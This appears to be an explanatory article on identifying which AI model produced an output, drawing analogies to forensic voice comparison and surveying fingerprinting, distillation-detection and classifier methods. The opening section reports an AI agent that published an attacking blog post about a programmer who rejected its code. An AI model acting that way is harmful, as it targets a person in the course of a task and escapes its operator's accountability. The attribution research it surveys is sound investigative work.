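# Verifying Which AI Model Produced an Output: Lessons from Forensic Speaker Comparison

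## The question, and how it resembles comparing voices

Model attribution means finding out which AI model produced a text, recording or conversation, or testing a claim about which model did. The question comes up when a harmful message circulates and nobody admits to running the system that wrote it, when a customer suspects that a service runs a cheaper model than it advertises, and when a developer believes that a rival has copied its model. Experts in forensic speaker comparison have dealt with a similar question since the 1960s, comparing the voice on a disputed recording with recordings of a known person.

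One such case began with bomb threats telephoned to the Pan American counter at Los Angeles airport. Paul Prinzivalli, a cargo handler the airline considered disgruntled, went to jail on the evidence that his voice sounded like the caller's. The linguist William Labov, who testified for the defense, describes the case in an essay on the University of Pennsylvania's website (1997) and dates it to 1987. Prinzivalli was a New Yorker, but Labov heard at once that the caller came from the Boston area. He then had to prove it to a West Coast judge who could not hear the difference between the two accents. The judge acquitted Prinzivalli, who had by then spent fifteen months in jail.

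In the parallel case, from February 2026, an AI agent (a program that uses language models to carry out tasks with little supervision) published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking a programmer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used Python library. The programmer's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how the agent's operator later came forward anonymously. If an investigator had suspected a particular model of writing the post, the post would be the questioned output, the text whose source is in dispute. The investigator would collect a reference sample, text known to come from the suspected model, and check whether the post resembles that sample more closely than it resembles text from other models that could have written it.

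### How a language model produces text

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, take as the starting point for their work on identifying models:

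P(text) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁ is the first token, y₂ the second, and the bar means "given". Models with different training assign different probabilities, and most attribution methods try to detect those differences. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same model can give different texts for the same prompt. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models thirty times each for a random number between 1 and 100. GPT-4o mostly spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, Llama 3.3 favored 53, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. A single answer of 42 therefore does little to distinguish GPT-4o from Qwen3-Max, but thirty answers distinguish them easily.

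Two settings change the probabilities without changing the model. The first, temperature, sharpens or flattens them before the draw. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and near temperature 0 the most likely token is almost always chosen. An examiner cannot always match this setting. According to release notes from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the caller asks for a non-default temperature. The second setting is the system prompt, which consists of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. Since every probability depends on the preceding text, a system prompt can shift all of them. The matplotlib agent ran with a persona file containing instructions to hold strong opinions, keep its answers short and swear when it fit. Reference samples collected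 without that file could differ from the post even if the same model wrote both.

### What "which model?" can mean

A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An endpoint is a network address through which a provider serves a model. A model family is a group of checkpoints that share ancestry or a developer's product line. Bruckner separates these levels and points out that providers often expose one checkpoint under several names, such as a dated version, a "latest" alias and a free tier.

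The same model can also behave differently at different providers. Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of the answers from a single deployment were typically 0.140 apart. Answers from the same model at two providers were 0.227 apart, and answers from different models were 0.463 apart. Some of the difference between providers may arise because some compress the weights to save money or had not yet installed an update.

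A deployed agent differs even more from a single checkpoint because it adds a persona, stored memory and tools, and may call on several models. The operator of the matplotlib agent reported switching between models from several providers so that no one company would see everything the agent did. Different messages from such an agent may therefore come from different models.

### Four tasks

Generic detection determines only whether a machine produced an output. As Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's Behind the Text?*, this is often not enough, because investigating harmful text may require tracing it to a model or its provider.

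The other three tasks closely resemble problems in forensic statistics. Christopher Saunders, a statistician who works mainly on handwriting, describes these problems in *Introduction to Forensic Source ID problems*, a talk for the US standards institute NIST. The question "In this list of 100 writers, who wrote this short note?" is an example of closed-set identification, which assumes that the true source is on the list. Ko and colleagues built a closed-set method for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama model families. It identified the right family for 99.7% of texts when the test texts came from the same model versions and kinds of writing as the training texts, compared with 20% for guessing. But it would also assign a text from a sixth family to one of these five.

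Source verification means deciding whether a specific writer wrote a note. The examiner needs samples from the suspect and from a relevant population, meaning the other sources that could have produced the note. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand and Duenyas, 2025) presents tests for a version of this problem in which the alternative to the named model is an unknown human or another model. It proves that if the alternative is distinguishable from the named model, the chances of a false positive and of a false negative both fall exponentially as the text gets longer. In the simplest case, doubling the length turns a bound of 10% into one of 1%.

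The remaining task is to decide whether two outputs of unknown origin share a source. An investigator might want to know whether one model wrote two harassing posts, and a positive answer would not identify the model. Ommen and Saunders (2018), in *Building a Unified Statistical Framework for the Forensic Identification of Source Problems*, treat this as a different statistical problem from verification, with its own pair of competing hypotheses. Saunders warns that the same evidence can lead to radically different answers depending on the question, and reports that people very commonly compute a statistic for one question and use it to answer the others.

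Saunders also lists an open-set version of identification, in which the true source may not be among the candidates, and calls it an open research area. Most real attribution problems are open-set because developers constantly release new models.

### Counting errors

Verification methods usually produce a similarity score, and a score above some threshold counts as a match. A false match means treating two sources as one, while a false rejection means treating one source as two.

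Suppose an examiner tests a method on ten pairs of texts of known origin. The five same-source pairs score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40, and the five different-source pairs score 65, 50, 30, 20 and 10. With a threshold of 55, the method wrongly accepts one different-source pair (65) and wrongly rejects one same-source pair (40), so both error rates are 20%. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER). Raising the threshold to 67 removes the false match but rejects two of the five same-source pairs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen same-source pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-source pair, and it does not depend on a threshold. Here the same-source pair scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for chance.

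Bruckner sent forty short prompts, ten tasks in four languages, to 165 models, many times each. He then compared half of each model's answers with the other half (165 same-model trials) and with the answers of every other model (27,060 different-model trials). The AUC was 0.971 and the EER was 7.3%. At the threshold that gives this EER, an auditor who checked 1,000 honest services would wrongly flag about 73. The conditions were favorable, since both halves of a model's answers came from the same collection run. When the reference sample came from a different provider than the tested one, the AUC fell to 0.880.

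### What the examiner can see

The methods an examiner can use depend on their access to the models. With the weights of both models, the examiner can compare the weights directly or compare the models' internal activity on the same input. The next best form of access is token probabilities, which let the examiner run the questioned text through the suspected model and see how probable that model makes each token. Many commercial services return only text, so the examiner has to estimate a model's tendencies from its replies to prompts.

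Shao and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a method has access only to a model's text. Their test set held 149 models built on seven base models, and the task was to decide whether one model derives from another, which is harder than recognizing the same model twice. A method with access to the models' internals reached an AUC of 0.896. The best text-only method, their own, reached 0.720 with 200 queries per model. At a threshold allowing 1% false matches, the method with internal access caught 63% of the true derivatives and the text-only method caught 37%. The text-only method's AUC rose from 0.607 when it sent each query once to 0.720 when it sent each query twenty times, after which the gains leveled off.

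Both Bruckner's method and this one need a suspect model that still answers queries. A harmful post is a fixed piece of text, and whatever wrote it may no longer be available. The examiner can query the candidate models as often as the budget allows but cannot get more text from the questioned source.

### How experts compare voices today

The acoustic-phonetic approach measures particular properties of speech. The *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), from OSAC, a US forensic standards body, describes the two that matter most in casework. Fundamental frequency is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and it depends largely on the size of the larynx. Formants are peaks in the spectrum of a vowel, associated with the length of the vocal tract. Both vary with what the speaker is saying and how loudly, so the expert averages them over long stretches of speech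 or compares the same vowel in both recordings.

Automatic speaker recognition measures sound at regular intervals instead of analyzing individual vowels and consonants. *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) describes a typical system, which takes a 20-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and represents the shape of its spectrum with about 14 numbers, or about 42 counting their rates of change. A statistical model turns these measurements into a score that reflects both how similar the two recordings are and how typical their shared features are, since two speakers may easily both have ordinary voices. In forensic work, a human expert supervises the process and chooses training and test recordings that suit the conditions of the case. The result is ideally a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the recordings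 come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers.

Forensic practitioners use different methods to compare voices. Morrison and Enzinger cite a 2011 survey in which 25 of 35 practitioners combined listening with acoustic measurement and seven used a supervised automatic system. In a 2016 INTERPOL survey, 20 of the 44 police agencies with speaker-recognition capabilities used supervised automatic systems, often alongside other methods. Twenty-one still compared spectrograms by eye, which is the basis of the "voiceprint" method that OSAC describes as discredited.

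### Where the analogy holds

Speech and model output are both behavior, whereas a fingerprint is an image of a fairly stable piece of anatomy. A difference between two voice recordings or two model outputs therefore means little until the examiner knows how much samples from the same source vary.

Poor and mismatched samples cause the same trouble. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which distorts the lowest formant of some vowels. Morrison and Enzinger note that mismatched recordings can make one speaker sound like two, or hide the differences between two speakers. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged, writing for the Acoustical Society of America, thought that a five-second bomb threat on a noisy line almost certainly contains too little information about the speaker. Editing, paraphrase and truncation can degrade text in a similar way, and *Every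 Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) examines how much identifying information survives them.

Some people also have a reason to cheat. A kidnapper on the telephone does not want to be recognized, whereas a bank customer wants the bank's voice system to recognize them. Bruckner considers a provider that spots an auditor's test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, answering all others with a cheaper one.

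### Where it fails

Some of the differences make models easier to examine than speakers. No suspect will sit for thousands of recordings, but Bruckner collected 326,047 responses from the 165 models for $34.44. An examiner who knows the prompt and settings behind the questioned output can also use them to produce the reference samples, whereas a phonetician usually can't have a defendant reproduce the conditions of the questioned recording.

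Other differences make the problem harder, and exact copying may be the most serious. Ladefoged advised checking whether a suspect has relatives or friends with very similar voices. Copies of a model can be identical, because anyone can download and run an openly released checkpoint, and every copy has the same output probabilities under the same settings. Even a correct attribution to such a checkpoint would not show who had run it.

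Models also change faster than voices do. A developer can replace the checkpoint behind an endpoint overnight, and Bruckner warns that reference samples need to be renewed after updates. Ko and colleagues trained their method on the oldest of four versions in each family and tested it on the three later ones. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and to 74.3% when the kind of writing changed as well.

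Models are harder to treat as separate sources when one is derived from another. Developers often train one model further to make another, or train a "student" on the outputs of a "teacher", a practice called distillation. Ko and colleagues correctly identified the teacher of every distilled model they tested. This helps a developer who suspects copying, but it complicates an investigator's work, because a text that strongly resembles the teacher's writing may have come from the student. A derived model can also lose its resemblance to its parent. Bruckner found that one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to the Qwen models than to any Llama.

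Finally, one model can adopt many styles, whereas few people command two dialects. OSAC's guide therefore treats a difference in regional accent as especially strong evidence that two recordings are of different speakers, and roughly that reasoning freed Prinzivalli. But a single line in a system prompt can switch a model's dialect, so a mismatch in dialect or tone between a questioned post and a reference sample excludes very little. Some of the signal does seem to survive changes in style. When Ko and colleagues gave their models persona instructions and unfamiliar kinds of writing, but kept the model versions the same, their method still identified the correct model family 98.0% of the time, though an ordinary persona is a milder test than a deliberate disguise.

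## What makes one model's output differ from another's

A measurement helps compare speakers only if it varies more between speakers than within one speaker. Average pitch would be useless if one speaker's pitch, from murmuring to shouting, covered everyone else's range. Forensic linguists depend on the same condition when they compare writing. They assume, according to Mikros (2025) in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, that each person has an idiolect, a distinctive way of using language, whose features recur consistently enough across that person's texts to allow comparison.

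Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how far models meet this condition. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 repeats of each, and divided the variance (a measure of spread) among its sources. The choice of model accounted for 51% of the variance in the number of ideas per reply, the prompt for 4%, and chance differences between repeats for 34%. For the originality of the ideas, the model accounted for 41%, the prompt for 36% and repeats for 11%. The number of ideas is therefore the better marker when an examiner does not know the prompt, but about half of its variance comes from sources other than the model. The model's share also includes the effect of the provider's default settings, which Haase and colleagues left in place.

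Many weak measurements of this kind might together identify a model, though no single one could. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how exciting each word is. Some models give higher ratings overall, and Kriegmair and Wulff separated this general bias from each model's own reactions to particular words. These word-specific reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. They were also consistent across scales, since a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models.

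### Telling five chatbots apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such differences identify the source of ordinary replies. They collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. They then adapted a language model to classify replies by source, training it on 10,000 replies per model and testing it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

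To find out what distinguished one model's replies from another's, Sun and colleagues altered the replies, trained a new classifier on the altered versions and tested it on replies altered in the same way.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
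| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Replies paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Replies translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Replies summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The models are distinguishable mostly by their choice of words. A much simpler classifier using only the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". The opening of a reply is especially revealing, since the first token alone gave around 50% accuracy.

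Paraphrase and translation replace most of those words, so the remaining signal must lie largely in the content of the replies. ChatGPT tended to add background and detail, while Claude kept to the main points. These results show that identifying information survives rewriting, but not that a classifier trained on unedited replies would recognize rewritten ones. An examiner who does not know how someone edited a questioned text cannot train a classifier on examples edited the same way.

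Sun and colleagues also compared replies directly, scoring their word overlap from 0 to 1. Two replies to the same prompt scored 0.660 on average when they came from the same model and 0.499 when they came from different models. Models therefore meet the condition for speaker comparison on this measure, at least when the prompt is the same.

### Where the differences come from

Developers set some of the differences before training starts, including the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Models with different tokenizers may build the same word from different pieces. A reader of the finished text sees only the word, so the tokenizer matters mainly to an examiner who compares token probabilities. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with its descendants in this way. Chinese-Llama-2, whose developers had enlarged the vocabulary, had a similarity of 0.70 to Llama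 2, while Code Llama had 0.78 despite nearly forty times as much additional training. This is only one comparison, and Chinese-Llama-2 had also learned from different text.

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Developers draw on many of the same sources, such as Wikipedia and the Common Crawl archive of web pages, but their models already differ after this stage. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 87.3% accurate at telling apart four models that had only been pretrained, compared with 25% for guessing. Models with the same architecture can also differ. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal activity of OpenLLaMA and Amber, which copy Llama's architecture but learned from other data, had little similarity to that of Llama 2.

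Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example dialogues and feedback on its replies. This training makes models easier to tell apart. The accuracy with which Sun and colleagues identified the source model rose to 96.3% for the post-trained versions of the same four models, and accuracy from formatting alone rose from 38.5% to 77.7%.

They also ran two experiments to separate the effect of post-training from that of the underlying model. In one, they trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, though they had started out identical. In the other, they trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and classification accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A model's most recent training data can therefore affect its text more than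 the underlying model does.

Sampling settings are much harder to identify from a model's output. When Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish replies that one Llama model had produced with different sampling methods, their accuracy never exceeded 60% for any pair of methods. Across five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. Collecting reference samples at a slightly wrong temperature may therefore barely affect this kind of classifier, though it is more likely to affect methods that rely on exact probabilities.

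### What varies within one model

An instruction in the prompt can remove a habit almost entirely. When Haase and colleagues told models not to use titles or colons, 99.99% of the models' ideas contained no colon, so an examiner could no longer use colons to tell the models apart. Other habits remain after such instructions. When Sun and colleagues asked for plain text without formatting, their accuracy at identifying which of four models wrote a text fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

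Personas change the wording more thoroughly. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models wrote encyclopedia articles under different political personas. Articles on the same subject shared few three-word sequences, with overlaps of 0.04 to 0.17, but their frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of" had a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. People who study authorship have long favored function words because, as Mikros notes, writers choose them unconsciously and find them hard to manipulate. But all English text uses these words heavily, so a similarity of 0.97 within one model helps identify that model only if texts from different models score clearly lower.

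A persona can make models easier to distinguish. When Haase and colleagues told the models that they were the most creative person on the planet, the variance in originality between models was three times as high as under the basic prompt. Some models responded strongly and others barely changed. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that some models can reproduce the style of a sample text very closely with suitable prompts and temperatures.

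Topic causes a different problem, because different models often give similar answers to the same question. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports on 25 models that each answered every open-ended prompt 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar replies to a prompt came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to the same prompt can resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Among such pairs, 20% to 32% exceeded the earlier paper's similarity threshold. The earlier paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the models do seem to converge, but less than the original comparison suggested.

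Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. If a questioned output and a reference sample both use the river comparison, the examiner learns almost nothing about the source from that match. However, many features of wording carry over from one subject to another. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, accuracy never fell below 88%.

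Less is known about changes of language. In the translation experiment, GPT-4o mini translated replies that the models had written in English, but a model writing directly in Chinese may have other habits. Mikros cites a study of 18 languages in which methods for attributing machine-written text became less accurate when applied across language families and scripts. Examiners can avoid part of this problem by collecting reference samples in each relevant language. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Sequence Is Enough*, where they told 51 models apart by their lists of numbers.

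Before answering, many recent models also generate a long chain of reasoning, which the service may hide. Haase and colleagues compared two variants of Qwen 3 235B and found that the one that reasons first gave 30 ideas per reply on average, while the other gave 48. Reference samples from the wrong variant could therefore differ noticeably in length from a questioned output.

### What weights, activations and probabilities reveal

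Shao and colleagues also explain why text-only methods are less accurate than those with access to a model's internals. Each layer passes its results through functions that compress them, so the output loses information about the weights. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the way a single artificial neuron's output changes with its input carries at least four times as much information about its weight as the output itself. Their text-only method therefore replaces words in a prompt with close synonyms and measures how the reply changes.

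An examiner with both models' weights can look for shared ancestry directly. Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) multiplies two weight matrices in each of a model's blocks, one that takes the signal in and one that sends it out, and subtracts a component that training produces in every model of this type. It then compares the remainder with its counterpart in the other model and averages the results over all blocks. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

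Thakur and Khoury's method gave Llama 2's chat version a similarity score of 0.995 against the original, while seven independently trained models of the same shape scored at most 0.0004. Someone hiding a copied model could shuffle its neurons without changing its output. Shuffling removed over 93% of the similarity found by a plain comparison of weights, but did not affect this method's score. The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width.

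Scores from different methods are not interchangeable. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a method that compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. With this method, unrelated models typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7 and derived ones above 0.9. A score of 0.6 would therefore be normal for unrelated models, but on Thakur and Khoury's scale it would be strong evidence of common ancestry.

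REEF compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The two models may have different numbers of neurons, so the method compares how each model relates a set of texts to one another:

1. The examiner runs the same texts, for instance 200 questions with answers, through both models and records the activations at one layer of each.
2. For each model, the examiner computes the similarity between the activations for every pair of texts. This produces a table of 200 rows and 200 columns, whatever the number of neurons.
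3. The examiner centers both tables, which removes what all the texts have in common.
4. The examiner multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the corresponding figure for each table with itself, combined as a geometric mean, gives a score from 0 to 1.

If H(X, Y) is the sum of products for models X and Y, the score is

similarity = H(X, Y) / √(H(X, X) × H(Y, Y))

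A high score means the two models treat the same texts as similar and the same texts as different. Reordering the neurons does not change the score, because it leaves the tables unchanged. At layer 18, models derived from Llama 2 scored about 0.997 against it, and unrelated models scored about 0.22.

Thakur and Khoury obtained weaker results with the same kind of comparison, an AUC of 0.86 on their set of small language models. Their weight-based method separated related and unrelated models in that set perfectly. All the small models were trained on the same collection of children's stories, so unrelated ones may represent the texts in similar ways. The unrelated models in the REEF experiments mostly had different training data, which would have made them easier to distinguish from related ones.

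Token probabilities can show whose outputs a model learned from. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use an earlier checkpoint of the suspected model for comparison. They take text from each possible teacher and measure how much more probable the later checkpoint makes it:

score = L(earlier) − L(later)

Here L is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, so a lower L means more probable text. Suppose L falls from 1.50 to 1.20 for teacher A's text and from 1.05 to 1.00 for teacher B's. B's text is still more probable under the later checkpoint, perhaps because B writes more predictably, but A has the higher score (a drop of 0.30 against 0.05) and is the more likely teacher.

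This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 models that Rawat and colleagues had trained themselves. Without the earlier checkpoint, probabilities failed to identify the teacher for every student of two of the three teachers. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven publicly released models, but accuracy fell to zero when the comparison used only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. This seriously limits the method when a provider hides the teacher's reasoning.

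### Shared weights and copied style

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's ancestry easy to detect in its weights, but longer training can obscure it. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored only 0.336 on Thakur and Khoury's measure, though unrelated models scored far lower. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, comparing weights directly failed for a descendant trained on 1.8 billion more tokens, whereas comparing activations still gave a similarity of 0.996 after 700 billion.

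A merged model has several parents. Zhang and colleagues examined one made by averaging the weights of three models, and its activations had similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 to all three. FuseLLM, which combined three models through their output probabilities instead, had a similarity of 0.9996 to Llama 2 but only 0.67 and 0.62 to the other two. Reporting only the closest match would leave out two of the three parents in each case.

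Distillation has the opposite effect to long fine-tuning, because it can copy a model's behavior without copying its weights. Thakur and Khoury trained student models from scratch to imitate a teacher's outputs. The students agreed with their teacher more often than independent models did, but their ancestry score was 0.002, about the same as for unrelated models.

"Same checkpoint", "same family" and "trained on its outputs" are therefore separate claims. Llama 2 and its chat version belong to the same family but are different checkpoints, and Thakur and Khoury's student models were trained on their teacher's outputs without descending from it. More than one claim can be true of the same model. The weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B descend from Qwen, but the model was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, so an examiner comparing weights and one comparing writing style could name different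 sources and both be right.

A resemblance in text may not establish any of these relationships. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training, it assigned 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. Grok might have learned from ChatGPT's outputs, directly or through web pages containing them, or the two developers might have trained their models toward a similar style. Rawat and colleagues found it much easier to name a teacher when they knew there was one than to decide whether there was one. When they tested their detection threshold on teachers it had not been set for, only 60.5% of decisions were correct, and the method falsely named a teacher for 5 of the 19 students whose real teacher was not among the candidates.

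## Generic detectors and classifiers with a fixed list of models

An investigator can check a suspicious text within minutes using a ready-made tool, either a generic detector or a closed-set classifier. The investigator does not need to gather a reference sample for the case, because the tool's developer has already collected examples. The result therefore depends on which models and human writers the developer included.

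### What a generic detector measures

Some detectors use a language model's token probabilities to measure how predictable a text is, on the theory that machines choose likely words more often than people do. Others are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and machine writing, which learn whatever features distinguish the two sets.

Detectors that treat predictable text as a sign of AI can misjudge plain human writing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, but only 11.6% after the researchers had used AI to revise them. Results also depend on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same human academic texts. Detectors can also fail in languages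 they were not built for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh.

The best commercial detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI output on the kinds of text they handle well. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram, which the NeurIPS conference has used to screen submissions. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. But it missed most of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a new model from Meta. An "AI" verdict from Pangram on a scientific abstract therefore deserves much more weight than a "human" verdict.

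### Why "machine-made" does not name the machine

Developers want a detector to respond to features that all machine-written texts share, so that it also works on models they have not tested. The better they succeed, the less its result helps to identify which model wrote a text. If a detector flags 99% of the texts from each of ten models, a flag does not change the relative probabilities that each of them wrote the text.

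Even a detector trained on a single model can flag text from other models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite the same abstracts and trained a separate detector on each version's rewrites. The detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while the one trained on GPT-4 detected only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. Detection carried over best between versions with similar vocabularies, which were often from the same generation but different companies. A flag from such a detector may hint at a model's generation, but it is weak evidence of who developed the model.

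### How LLMmap names a model

Closed-set classifiers do name a model. One of the best known is a security tool that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, modeled on programs that identify a remote computer's operating system from its replies to unusual messages. It works as follows:

1. The developers choose the queries. A good query gets different answers from different models but similar answers from one model under different system prompts. From about 50 possibilities, a search repeatedly added the query that most improved accuracy, ending with eight. They include a request for bomb-making instructions, a question about the model's training cutoff and a greeting in three languages.
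2. They put the queries to 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and other instructions. These variations teach the classifier which differences to ignore.
3. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts each query and each answer into 1,024 numbers.
4. A small neural network combines the eight query-answer pairs and picks one of the 42 models.

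To identify the model behind an unknown service, an examiner sends it the same eight queries and applies the last two steps to the answers.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini and colleagues found that SOLAR and OpenChat, neither of them made by OpenAI, both identified themselves as OpenAI models, probably because their developers had trained them on OpenAI outputs. LLMmap can still use such answers, because even a wrong answer helps distinguish a model if the model gives it consistently.

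Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight queries, under system prompts and settings absent from the training data. With three queries, accuracy was about 90%. The lowest accuracy, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B, which the classifier tended to confuse with models fine-tuned from it.

A second version of LLMmap can add new models without retraining. It condenses the eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers and selects the model with the most similar stored signature. Accuracy was 91% for models used in training and 81% for models added afterwards.

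One signature is always the most similar, however, even if the true source is missing from the database. Pasquini and colleagues first tried rejecting any match beyond a fixed distance, but typical distances varied too much from model to model. They then trained another classifier to detect whether the true source was missing, using six statistics about the distances to all stored signatures, such as their average and minimum. They tested it on ten new models, with the correct signature present in half the trials. It was correct 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

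### Newer ways to question a model

LLMmap's queries are conspicuous, and a service may refuse to answer them. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran the eight queries through a filter for jailbreak attempts, which flagged four. A filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of 144 pairings of a query with a specialized assistant, such as one for medicine or shopping.

AdaptPrint, published in August 2026, instead asks ordinary questions about the service's own subject. It then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

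- The candidates answer the same question, and the method compares their answers with the service's.
- The candidates receive the beginning of the service's answer and continue it. The method compares each continuation with what the service actually wrote.
- The service and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the service's first answer as context.

Each comparison gives equal weight to similarity in meaning and to shared short sequences of words. To reduce the influence of a hidden system prompt, the second and third comparisons start the candidates from text that the service produced under that prompt.

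Li and colleagues tested 12 of their 27 candidate models under 18 system prompts. AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time with three starting questions, or six queries to the service. With one starting question, it was right between 56% and 66% of the time, depending on the question. LLMmap scored 36.6% in the same test, compared with its original 95.3%. Much of the gap probably comes from the reference data, which Li and colleagues had collected under one general system prompt. When they added reference data from the other system prompts and cut the list to the 12 tested models, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%. An accuracy figure for one of these methods therefore means little without the list of candidates and the test conditions.

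The integer-sequence method of Meng and colleagues, from November 2026, needs only one query, which instructs a model to choose 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 by first instinct, without using tools. One part of the classifier measures overall patterns, such as how often each number appears, and another examines how each number relates to those before it. With 51 models on the list, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the classifier identified the right model 92.7% of the time from one answer and 97.1% from four. Using only the first 32 numbers, it was right 50.3% of the time.

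Most of the mistakes were between models from the same developer, and with four answers, all the mistakes were. The method would therefore be better suited to identifying the developer than the exact version. But Meng and colleagues did not control the system prompts or generation settings, and they randomly split answers from the same collection between training and testing, so it is unknown how well the method works on a service with an unfamiliar system prompt. They also did not test any model outside the list.

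### Limits with derived models

A company that copies a model often fine-tunes it before offering it to customers. In *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing methods could trace such models to their source. They took Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral as possible origins and examined 30 open models and two commercial services.

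Two of the methods, TRAP and ProFLingo, use the original model's weights to construct a strange-looking prompt that makes that model give a chosen answer. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it may derive from the original. TRAP recognized the original models but missed their fine-tuned versions, and its AUC was 0.67 for Llama and 0.55 for Llama 2, close to chance. ProFLingo did much better on Llama 2, with an AUC of 0.93. But in the test for descent from Llama, an unrelated Mistral model gave the chosen answer 20% of the time, while Guanaco, a true derivative, gave it only 14% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch Guanaco would also have implicated the Mistral model.

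Yang and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the examiner not knowing how a company has customized a model, and partly to the examiner having only text to work with. Their method avoids some of these problems by having the owner plant a secret token in the model before release. It reached an AUC of 1.00 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Llama 2, but it could not recognize Code Llama, whose long additional training had moved its weights far from Llama 2's. It also cannot identify a model whose owner did not plant a token.

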